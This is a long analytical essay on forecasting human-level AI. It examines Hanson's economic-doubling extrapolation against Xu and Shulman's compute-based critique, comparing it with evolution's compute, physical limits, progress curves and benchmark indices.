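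If AI progress sped up in proportion to the rate at which compute doubles, its pace relative to economic growth would be two to four times what it was, and the original estimate of twenty economic doublings would fall to between five and ten. Those doublings would take 75 to 150 years in an economy that still doubles every 15 years.

The em scenario is more sensitive to this number than the ten-month figure is. Hanson expects ems within about a century, or 6.7 doublings. If AI's relative pace triples, ordinary AI also needs 6.7 doublings and arrives at the same time as ems. If the pace increases by more than that, ordinary AI arrives first and no age of ems precedes it. Hanson's assumption of a constant relative pace therefore sets the length of the em era and helps to ensure that there is one.

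Recent investment also weakens his reply about fast researchers, which assumes that a general increase in research capacity would spread across many fields. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and less to better hardware. Investors put much more money into one field, and owners of fast ems might do the same if they thought human-level AI was the most valuable thing to work on.

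Hanson could reply that the size of the economy must limit such a boom. His 1998 paper says that some activities often grow much faster than the economy, but almost always slow down as its size begins to limit them. There are signs that AI is approaching that point. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models is growing about 5-fold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can sustain the faster rate for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains, their growth will depend more on growth in total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and seven more doublings would bring it to roughly the world's annual economic output.

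This is a good reason not to extend the recent trend for a century. It is a weaker reason to rule out human-level AI before spending reaches its limit, because the progress made during a boom remains after the boom ends. The 1998 paper also describes a rare exception, in which a fast-growing activity changes the economy so much that the whole economy starts to grow as fast as that activity, as happened with farming and industry. Hanson thinks machines that can replace human workers would probably cause the next such change. To argue that the economy will hold AI back, he has to assume that AI will still be far from human level when spending reaches its limit, which is what the estimate was supposed to establish.

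Hanson could also reply that people have been this impressed before. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said that the boom of the time looked much like earlier ones, including those of the 1960s and 1990s, when people also pointed to striking demonstrations. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, was a large step, but in his view no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. That was a reasonable argument against treating one success as a change in the trend, but it is a weaker answer to a rise in inputs that has continued since 2010.

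Economic growth is unlikely to settle the matter soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. At 4–5%, output would double about once in that period. But they also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will affect growth after long and variable delays. If they are right about both growth and capabilities, AI could cover much of the remaining distance to human level during a single economic doubling, compared with a twentieth under Hanson's conversion.

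## Working out how much input growth an estimate requires

Hanson measured the time to human-level AI in economic doublings, while Xu and Shulman measured it in compute growth, which made the same forecast look very different. The compute available for AI research grew roughly 1,000-fold during the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents judged. If subfields covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in that time, and progress stays linear, each further 5% will come with another 1,000-fold increase. Xu and Shulman combined these increases up to the forecast date and asked whether human-level AI could plausibly require that much growth.

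### The calculation

The calculation starts from the 372 years that AI Impacts derived from Hanson's survey. It assumes that the world economy will keep growing 3.5% a year and that the price of a FLOP will keep falling tenfold every 7.7 years.

1. Spending on the largest training run grows in line with the economy. Over 372 years it rises by a factor of 1.035^372, or about 360,000, which is 5.6 orders of magnitude.
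2. The price of compute falls tenfold 372 / 7.7 = 48.3 times, so a dollar buys about 10^48 times as much calculation.
3. Together these make 5.6 + 48.3 = 53.9 orders of magnitude. Xu and Shulman drop the fractions and write 10^53.
4. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest training run at the end of the wait would therefore use about 10^76 FLOP.

The same steps work for a wait of any length. If *C* is the compute of the largest run *t* years after 2020, then

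$$\log_{10} C = 23 + t\left(\log_{10} 1.035 + \frac{1}{7.7}\right) \approx 23 + 0.145\,t$$

On these trends, compute grows tenfold about every seven years. The answers of the most experienced respondents to the 2016 survey imply 142 years, for which the formula gives 10^43.6 FLOP. Xu and Shulman round this down to 10^43. The answers of all the respondents imply 36 years, for which the formula gives about 10^28 FLOP.

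The economist William Nordhaus estimated that, by the time of his study, computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. That is 12 to 14 orders of magnitude, and the 372-year forecast requires about four times as many.

The result does not depend on the exact trend chosen. If the price of compute fell tenfold only every 12 years, the final training run would still use more than 10^59 FLOP. Including growth in AI's share of total spending, which Xu and Shulman left out, would have made the figure larger. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had found that compute for the largest deep learning models grew tenfold a year for several years. Even at the 5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for leading language models, six years add about four orders of magnitude, whereas the formula allows less than one.

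### How much compute evolution used

A figure of 10^76 FLOP is hard to interpret without a comparison. Evolution is a natural choice because it produced human intelligence through undirected trial and error. If this process succeeded with a certain amount of computation, engineers should not need vastly more, since they could at worst imitate it.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of all the calculation that nervous systems have ever done. Animals with neurons have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much calculation as a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP per second:

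$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

On Xu and Shulman's trends, in 2144, after about 124 years, a single training run would use as much compute as evolution did. The 372-year forecast implies that people would still lack human-level AI for another 248 years, while compute grew tenfold every seven years to 10^35 times the amount evolution used.

The same threshold can be expressed as a survey answer. The forecast ends before a training run overtakes evolution only if a researcher says that the subfield covered at least 13% of the distance in twenty years. Twelve of the fifteen people in Hanson's survey gave lower figures.

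Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made an earlier estimate by counting neurons. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second in a very simple model and more than 10^10 in a highly detailed one. A computer that replayed a billion years of evolution in a single year would then need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. (The factors they list actually give about 10^34 at the low end.)

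These figures are speeds, whereas Cotra's is a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so running for a year at the top speed in their range would take about 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The 142-year forecast falls inside the range, but the 372-year forecast exceeds its top by more than 24 orders of magnitude.

Both estimates probably overstate what engineers would need, because much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these inefficiencies could lower the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

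There are also reasons to think that 10^41 FLOP is too low. The estimate includes the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. Nuño Sempere, one of the critics whose arguments Ahuja and Schmidt collected, suggested two simulated environments for comparison, the video game Minecraft and a detailed model of the atmosphere. Running either for a billion years would add less than 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible. Another critic, who writes as Meandering Moose, proposed simulating every atom in all living things and their surroundings, and arrived at 10^60 FLOP by assuming 1 FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think such a simulation would take much more computation than that, but it is hard to see why evolving intelligence would require tracking individual atoms.

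A more serious problem is that evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck. Every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. Human existence therefore does not show that repeating Earth's history would usually produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this objection loses some or all of its force, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Xu and Shulman think it unlikely that intelligence is much harder to evolve than Earth's history suggests, partly because similar abilities evolved separately in different lineages.

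Using Hanson's own model of how often civilisations arise, Erdil estimated that a correction for luck would add at most six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure, raising it to 10^47. With this correction, the 142-year forecast is defensible on this test, but the 372-year forecast is still 29 orders of magnitude too high. Xu and Shulman also call the 142-year result more arguable, but they still find it extremely high because it would mean that deliberate design gives engineers no great advantage over natural selection.

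### How much compute physics allows

Physics provides a separate comparison. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary computing is irreversible, meaning it constantly discards information. For example, adding two numbers and keeping only the sum loses the original pair.

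Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this minimum into a limit on the energy efficiency of computer chips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten bit erasures per FLOP, one joule can power at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule.

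At that limit, a training run of 10^76 FLOP would need about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would take almost 3 × 10^22 years to emit that much energy, or about two trillion times the age of the universe. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules of usable energy a year, so a billion years of perfectly efficient computing using all of that energy would yield only about 10^53 FLOP.

Erdil made a second estimate of evolution's compute from the Earth's energy budget. After allowing for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for all the energy that contributes nothing to evolution, he reached 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead converted energy to FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40, and then of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. They admit that converting sunlight into FLOP is strange. However, counting animals and counting energy give answers within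 a few orders of magnitude of each other, which is a small difference compared with the gap of 35 orders of magnitude that matters here.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 10^23 |
| Learning during one human lifetime, as Forethought estimates it | 10^24 |
| Largest run after 36 years of past growth | 10^28 |
| All nervous systems in evolution (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Largest run after 142 years | 10^43 |
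| Evolution, from the Earth's energy budget (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Evolution, highest estimate by Shulman and Bostrom | 10^51 |
| A billion years of the Earth's energy at the Landauer limit | 10^53 |
| Simulating every atom of life for a billion years | 10^60 |
| Largest run after 372 years | 10^76 |

The comparison with evolution is a stronger argument against the forecast than the comparison with physics. The physics comparison shows only that nobody could build an ordinary computer to do this much calculation, and a task could in principle require more compute than the universe can supply. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less, so nobody should need that much.

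### The same 300 years in different inputs

Hanson's twenty doublings cover a similar stretch of time but do not sound absurd. They multiply the economy by 2^20, or about a million. The next table applies several past growth rates to his three centuries.

| What grows | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| World economy at 3.5% a year | 67 years | 10^4.5 |
| World economy, doubling every 15 years | 50 years | 10^6 |
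| Calculation per dollar | 7.7 years | 10^39 |
| Compute of the largest run, with spending growing 3.5% a year | 6.9 years | 10^43 |
| Compute of the largest run at the rate Amodei and Hernandez found | 1 year | 10^300 |

The last row shows that extrapolating a short boom over centuries can easily give a meaningless result. Xu and Shulman avoided this by using rates from the two decades before Hanson's survey. A check of this kind should use input growth over the period the researchers were judging, because that growth accompanied the progress they reported.

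Xu and Shulman read Hanson's doublings as a measure of inputs. They take him to believe that AI still needs many times the input growth of the past twenty years, however quickly that growth arrives. They are right that he is not simply counting years, but his doublings represent steps in general innovation, which don't require a fixed increase in compute.

This distinction helps Hanson less than it seems to. If computer hardware kept improving at its past pace relative to the economy, as his conversion assumes AI will, compute would become about 90 times cheaper with each 15-year doubling of the economy, and 10^39 times cheaper after twenty doublings. Hanson avoids this figure because he expects hardware progress to slow. But he thinks the slowdown would also delay AI, so he cannot use the slowdown to lower the compute requirement without lengthening the wait.

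### Which assumption to give up

Xu and Shulman's result shows that three assumptions can't all be true: a typical subfield covers about 5% of the distance in twenty years, each remaining 5% will take as long, and inputs will keep growing as they did. Anyone who drops one of them can avoid the absurd conclusion.

Replacing Hanson's sample with the 2016 survey shortens the wait to 36 years and reduces the compute for the final training run to 10^28 FLOP, far below any estimate for evolution. But many of the 2016 respondents had worked mainly during the boom that Amodei and Hernandez measured. If that boom's tenfold annual growth continued for another 36 years, the largest run would reach 10^59 FLOP. Spending would have to rise more than sevenfold every year, and a project that began at $10 million would cost more than the world's annual output after about eight years. Xu and Shulman therefore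 think that even the short forecasts have a version of the same problem.

They would replace the straight line with progress that comes mostly near the end. As support, they cite the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and people, whose brains differ in size by less than a factor of ten.

The researchers' descriptions of the past may still be accurate. Natural language processing or robotics could have come only 5% of the way between 1992 and 2012, and the error would then be assuming that the next 95% will resemble it. The check also does not show that human-level AI is near. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is 18 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used, and reaching it would take over a century at the growth rates in the calculation. A forecaster could accept Xu and Shulman's whole argument against 372 years and still expect to wait for most of that century.

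### Whether more compute would be enough

Hanson's defenders could object that a lack of compute is not what holds AI back. If researchers do not know how to build a general intelligence, a larger computer will not solve that problem. The 10^76 FLOP would then just happen to be available by 2392, and the forecast would not imply that AI needs that much compute.

The comparison with evolution provides a partial answer, because a large enough search can replace some of the missing knowledge. Shulman and Bostrom describe a version of this argument in which engineers run genetic algorithms, programs that vary and select designs as natural selection does, until one of them produces intelligence. Such a search still requires some understanding. Jennifer Lin, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection, lists three things it would need: a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs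 to search, and a way to connect those designs to the environment. She doubts that the environment would be a technical obstacle, but thinks that evolution searched a much larger range of designs than current AI methods cover, and that nobody yet knows how to specify that range.

Lin's point is a reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive on the day compute reaches 10^41 FLOP. It is a much weaker reason to expect a further 248 years of failure, during which researchers could run the search many times over and learn from the results. Compute also helps people find and use better methods. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more at larger scales.

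### Whether Hanson would accept the requirement

Hanson might not regard an enormous compute requirement as absurd. He did not reply to the draft Xu and Shulman sent him, so his view has to be inferred from his other writing. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he asks why algorithms and hardware have improved at roughly the same rate, even though large companies make hardware and many small groups write algorithms. One of his explanations is that people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but can test most of them only when hardware improves. He says this roughly fits what he has heard about algorithm design. A reader of Xu and Shulman's argument inferred that Hanson would probably accept a need for several tens of orders of magnitude more compute.

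Accepting the number would make his position consistent, but he would still have to explain why engineers need 10^35 times as much compute as evolution. The most promising explanation is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, but the correction based on his own model of civilisations is far too small to account for a factor of that size.

Hanson's view that algorithms improve as fast as hardware also makes the requirement larger. The 48 orders of magnitude from cheaper compute would come with about 48 more from better algorithms. Effective compute would then grow by about 102 orders of magnitude before AI reached human level. Forethought estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, perhaps more, before it reaches its limits. At Hanson's rate, algorithms would gain those 12 in about 92 years.

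### What happens when the trend reaches its limits

As Xu and Shulman acknowledge, 10^76 FLOP will never be available if computers stay irreversible. But if compute stops growing, the forecast no longer has the conditions under which researchers saw their 5% progress. This answers the objection that Xu and Shulman attribute to Hanson a future that nobody expects.

Forethought estimates that, from 2025, chips could become about six orders of magnitude more efficient before they approach the Landauer limit. It also estimates that the world could power about five orders of magnitude more chip capacity with energy collected on Earth, and about nine more by capturing everything the Sun emits. Together with the efficiency gains, that makes 20 orders of magnitude. At Xu and Shulman's growth rate, compute would reach the limit for energy collected on Earth around 2100 and the limit for the Sun's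 full output around 2163. By the later date, a subfield that had covered 5% of the distance every twenty years since 1992 would be about 43% of the way to human level.

To cover the other 57% at the same pace, the subfield would need more than two centuries of progress without any growth in compute. That could happen if progress depends mainly on time and ideas, but researchers observed this pace while compute was growing 1,000-fold, so it is poor evidence that progress would continue without such growth. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could raise the ceiling. Hanson expects that computers will eventually need it to limit their power use, and that even parallel hardware will then improve much more slowly. He adds that if hardware drives algorithms, gains in algorithms will slow by a comparable amount.

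## Choosing how progress responds to added inputs

Xu and Shulman avoid the absurd compute requirement by dropping the assumption that every 1,000-fold increase in compute brings equal progress. If one such increase covered 5% of the distance to human level, the next might cover more or less. A forecaster has to assume some curve relating progress to compute, and the choice of curve can move the forecast date by three centuries.

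### The candidate curves

Let *x* be the number of orders of magnitude by which an input has grown since some starting date, and *P* the share of the distance to human level covered since then. The simplest curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the input:

$$P = kx$$

Every tenfold increase in inputs then covers the same share, *k*. Hanson's extrapolation matches this curve whenever inputs grow at a steady percentage rate, because each tenfold increase then takes the same amount of time.

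A power law connects the input *I* to some measure of performance *Y*:

$$Y = aI^{\alpha}$$

The constant *a* sets the units, and the exponent *α* is roughly the percentage by which *Y* rises when the input rises by 1%. If *α* is 0.1, a 1,000-fold increase in the input doubles *Y*. Plotted against the logarithm of the input, a power law is a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of *Y* but bends upward on a chart of *Y* itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, treats the time horizon as a power law in compute, so the same systems seem to improve steadily on a chart in the logarithm of hours and at an accelerating rate on a chart in hours.

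For end-loaded progress, suppose that the first three orders of magnitude cover a share *p*, and that each further three cover *r* times as much as the three before, with *r* greater than 1:

$$P = p\,\frac{r^{x/3} - 1}{r - 1}$$

If the distance to human level is measured in *Y*, a power law is an end-loaded curve of this kind, with *r* equal to 1,000^*α*.

End-loading can also come from feedback, when AI helps to improve AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with a capability index *F* that runs from 0, for AI that automates coding, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

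$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta e^{\rho F} R^{1/2}$$

*R* is the compute used for research, and *θ* and *ρ* are constants. The model sets *ρ* so that the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the top of the index as at the bottom. If compute doubles every six months, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude during the first half and 0.15 during the second. The model assumes the tenfold speed-up, so it illustrates end-loading but doesn't provide evidence for it.

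Replacing a straight line with a curve does not guarantee an earlier date, because the curve can flatten. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If compute stood in for technology, and a 1,000-fold increase cut the human-only share from 100% to 95%, automating half the tasks would take about 41 orders of magnitude more compute, automating 90% would take about 135, and AI would never automate all of them.

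### A worked example

The illustrative figures below start from Hanson's typical answer, that AI covered 5% of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012, while compute grew by three orders of magnitude. They compare the straight line with a curve on which each further three orders of magnitude doubles the gain.

| Growth in compute since 1992 | Distance covered, linear in the logarithm | Distance covered, gain doubles each time |
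|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 5% | 5% |
| 10^6 | 10% | 15% |
| 10^9 | 15% | 35% |
| 10^12 | 20% | 75% |
| 10^13.2 | 22% | 100% |
| 10^60 | 100% | – |

On the doubling curve, the successive gains are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the remaining 25% takes a little over one more order of magnitude. Setting *P* to 1, *p* to 0.05 and *r* to 2 in the formula gives 2^(x/3) = 21, so *x* is about 13.2.

At the old pace of three orders of magnitude every twenty years, the 60 orders needed on the straight line take 400 years from 1992, until 2392, and the 13.2 needed on the doubling curve take 88 years, until 2080. But compute has grown faster since then. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If that rate had begun in 2012 and continued, the 10.2 orders remaining on the doubling curve would take about 15 years, until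 2027, and the 57 remaining on the straight line would take about 82 years, until 2094. Faster input growth alone therefore brings the straight-line date forward by about as much as switching to the doubling curve does. A forecaster who makes both changes should say how much each contributes.

The example assumes that the 5% is correct and that compute is the only input that matters. The doubling is also arbitrary. The 1,000-fold growth before 2012 refers to the compute available for AI research, whereas the fivefold rate refers to the largest training runs, which have taken a growing share of the total.

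A forecaster could instead count effective compute, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates is growing about tenfold a year. This count has to include gains from better algorithms before 2012, so it would be a mistake to apply the tenfold rate to the 10.2 missing orders of magnitude and forecast human-level AI ten years after 2012. If those algorithmic gains matched the gains from hardware, as Hanson believes they roughly did, then the first 5% of the distance took six orders of magnitude of effective compute, the whole distance takes about 26, and the remaining 20 take until 2032.

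### What papers, patents and benchmarks suggest

Economic data offer one way to choose an exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared several measures of AI research with the computing power and labour available in the United States. They found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. To explain the gap they used a production function, an equation for how much a given combination of inputs produces:

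$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people in computer science occupations, and *A* is productivity. In competitive markets, each input's exponent equals its share of income. American research and development organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on employees, which leaves an exponent of 0.20 for compute. (For the whole American economy, the exponent for capital is about 0.45.) In ten years compute doubles five times, or grows 32-fold, and 32^0.20 is 2, so the predicted growth in papers is one doubling per decade.

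Any two steadily growing series will fit each other well, so the close fit matters less than the fact that the weight came from payroll data rather than from the record of AI progress. But this simple calculation assumes that the workforce stays constant. If the number of researchers also grew 3% a year, output would double about every seven and a half years.

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, improved faster. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, and found that it and other benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suspect that AI took a growing share of all computing. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes the chips most used for AI, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Compute for milestone models doubled about every six months over the same years. With a weight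 of 0.20, five such doublings double output once, which takes 2.5 years. The same weight can therefore account for both the slow and the fast series if each is paired with the right measure of compute.

Scaling laws, which describe how a particular kind of model improves with training compute, usually have exponents between 0.05 and 0.15. The next table shows the results of the worked example for exponents in this range and for the 0.20 from the production function.

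| Exponent | Each further 1,000-fold increase multiplies the gain by | Orders of magnitude in all | Years from 1992 at the old pace | Years from 2012 at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the logarithm | 1 | 60 | 400 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 19 | 129 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 13 | 88 | 15 |
| 0.15 | 2.8 | 10 | 70 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 9 | 59 | 8 |

The doubling in the worked example thus corresponds to an exponent in the middle of the usual range. The lowest two figures in the last column are already wrong, because the typical subfield on Hanson's list had not reached human level by 2020 or 2023. This rules out combining a 5% start, an exponent of 0.15 or more, and fivefold annual growth. It doesn't refute the production function, because its exponent should be paired with the slower growth of total computing power.

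The table also assumes that the distance to human level is a distance in *Y*, but there is little reason to think that papers or patents measure it. No particular number of papers a year amounts to human-level AI. Scaling laws have a further problem, because they often describe how a model's errors fall. With an exponent of 0.1, a 1,000-fold increase in compute halves the error that more compute can remove. The first such increase removes half of the original amount, the next a quarter and the one after an eighth, so most of the progress toward zero error comes early. If the forecaster instead counts successes that double with each increase, the same exponent makes most of the progress come late.

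### The comparison with chimpanzees

Xu and Shulman argue for end-loading partly by comparing chimpanzees with people, who can do much more with brains less than ten times as large. They expect that researchers would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities at much less than 90% of the way to human level. But chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce people, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size.

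The evidence supports the argument's anatomical premise that the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain. People have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion, a difference of half an order of magnitude (*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*). The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, where people have about 16 billion neurons (*The uniqueness of the human brain*) and chimpanzees 8 billion (*The elephant brain in numbers*). *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only for its number of neurons.

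The 90% figure is correct only on a logarithmic scale. A chimpanzee has a third as many neurons as a person, but if we count orders of magnitude up from a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons, a chimpanzee is 92% of the way to a person. A logarithmic scale is appropriate here because the question is how much the last order of magnitude contributes.

In the worked example, the chimpanzee comparison is stronger evidence against the straight line than against the doubling curve, though it doesn't fit the doubling curve easily either. An AI half an order of magnitude short of human level would be 99% of the way to human level on the straight line and 89% on the doubling curve. Brain size may correspond better to the size of a model than to its training compute. Douglas and Verstyuk explain that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, and that compute is best used by increasing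 both together. A model three times as large then needs about ten times as much compute, which lowers the two figures to 98% and 78%. If a chimpanzee's abilities rate far below these figures, progress must be even more concentrated near the end than in the example.

The anatomical evidence about brains is stronger than the inference from it to AI. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that people differ from chimpanzees mainly because they have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, and that going from having neither to having both cannot happen twice. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* similarly describes how imitation and teaching allowed people to improve their tools over historical time, whereas the evidence for either in great apes is weak. A person raised without language, teaching or inherited technology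 would presumably achieve far less with the same brain.

Experiments with children support the same conclusion. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to children aged two and a half and to chimpanzees aged ten on average. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving physical objects, but the children did much better on social ones. This suggests that an early advantage in learning from others contributes much of the later gap between humans and chimpanzees. It doesn't show that adults and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning, since toddlers still have much of their development ahead of them.

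*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a different objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all three. This makes a large late jump less surprising. But AI developers try to improve useful skills at every stage, so they would probably find such changes earlier.

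Language models also learn from human writing, so they inherit much of human culture at the start of their training. If culture explains most of the gap, AI may have received that boost well before human level, and the comparison gives little reason to expect another one near human level. The comparison is better evidence that a small increase in inputs can sometimes bring a large increase in ability than that this large increase will come near human level.

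Xu and Shulman also use the surveys as support. End-loaded progress would explain why many researchers reported acceleration and why their direct forecasts were much earlier than Hanson's extrapolation. But compute also began growing faster around 2010, which would have sped up progress even on the straight line. We can't tell from reports of acceleration whether the curve was steeper or inputs grew faster unless we know how fast the inputs were growing.

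### Why a steady index does not give a date

Some measures of AI ability do rise in a straight line as compute grows by factors of ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* for each model, and relates it to training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *b* rises as algorithms improve. The average estimate of *k* is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units if algorithms stay the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, a gap that would take 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute to close without better algorithms. These figures don't establish that progress is linear in the logarithm of inputs or that Hanson chose the right curve.

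The straightness depends partly on how the index converts test scores into ability. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again once the test is too easy. Under this assumption, a fixed gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, so a straight line in the index is a power law in the odds. The same research finds that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. Combining the two formulas makes the time horizon a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.62, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about four times as long. If the distance to human level were measured in hours, progress would be strongly end-loaded.

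Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure has units that represent equal amounts of ability. With the logistic curve, going from 27% to 88% on any benchmark counts as three times as large a gain as going from 27% to 50%. Other curves could fit the results about as well but would space the models differently. Without the assumption of a common shape, the data give only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Measuring ability in minutes of time horizon also gives strange results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of 293 minutes with 50% reliability and Opus 4.6 tasks of 719 minutes, so one minor upgrade would outweigh all earlier progress in AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues more generally that slopes and turning points in benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units.

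Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the index and says its absolute values are meaningless by themselves. It fixes two models at 130 and 150 points for convenience, and warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with the score. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ECI had no human baseline and no score that corresponded to artificial general intelligence.

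Even if progress follows a perfectly straight line, a forecaster needs to know where human level lies on it. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. At that rate, human level is one year away if it is 14 points above today's best model and ten years away if it is 140 points above, and both forecasts fit the past data equally well.

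### Detecting a wrong curve

The most useful check is to plot progress against the logarithm of inputs as well as against time. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year on the index, compared with 14 points a year later. This acceleration could be end-loading, or it could reflect faster growth in inputs, since developers were also spending more compute on answering questions and on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. If those inputs grew faster than before, each tenfold increase in inputs may have contributed as much progress as earlier ones.

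A forecaster can also fit several curves to early results and see which best predicts later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves over time *t*, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola:

$$y = a + bt, \qquad y = a + be^{ct}, \qquad y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

The hyperbola reaches infinity at the date *t*₀. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a set of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. But on each measure several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and their forecasts differ widely. The fourth measure,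 in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The speed-up may therefore be largest in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

A good fit to past results is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons that others had described as exponential, and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and did not offer their own. Two months later, Epoch AI tested the trend and found that even the logarithm of the time horizon was accelerating, which counts against their curve.

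Part of the acceleration in AI capability measured in 2024 may come from a change in benchmarks. Lewis notes that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and concentrate on mathematics and coding, where reasoning models excel. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated steady progress, its method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In its real data, capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the doubling it had set as its threshold. However, assuming that the old trend continues can also lead to errors, since a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

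The most direct test of Hanson's method is to ask about the same subfields again, with the same endpoint, after a known increase in inputs. If inputs grow fivefold a year from 2012, a typical subfield would be 17% of the way from its 1992 starting point to the endpoint by 2022 on the straight line, and 45% on the doubling curve. By the end of 2026 the figures would be about 21% and 91%, a gap wide enough that even vague judgements should show which is closer.

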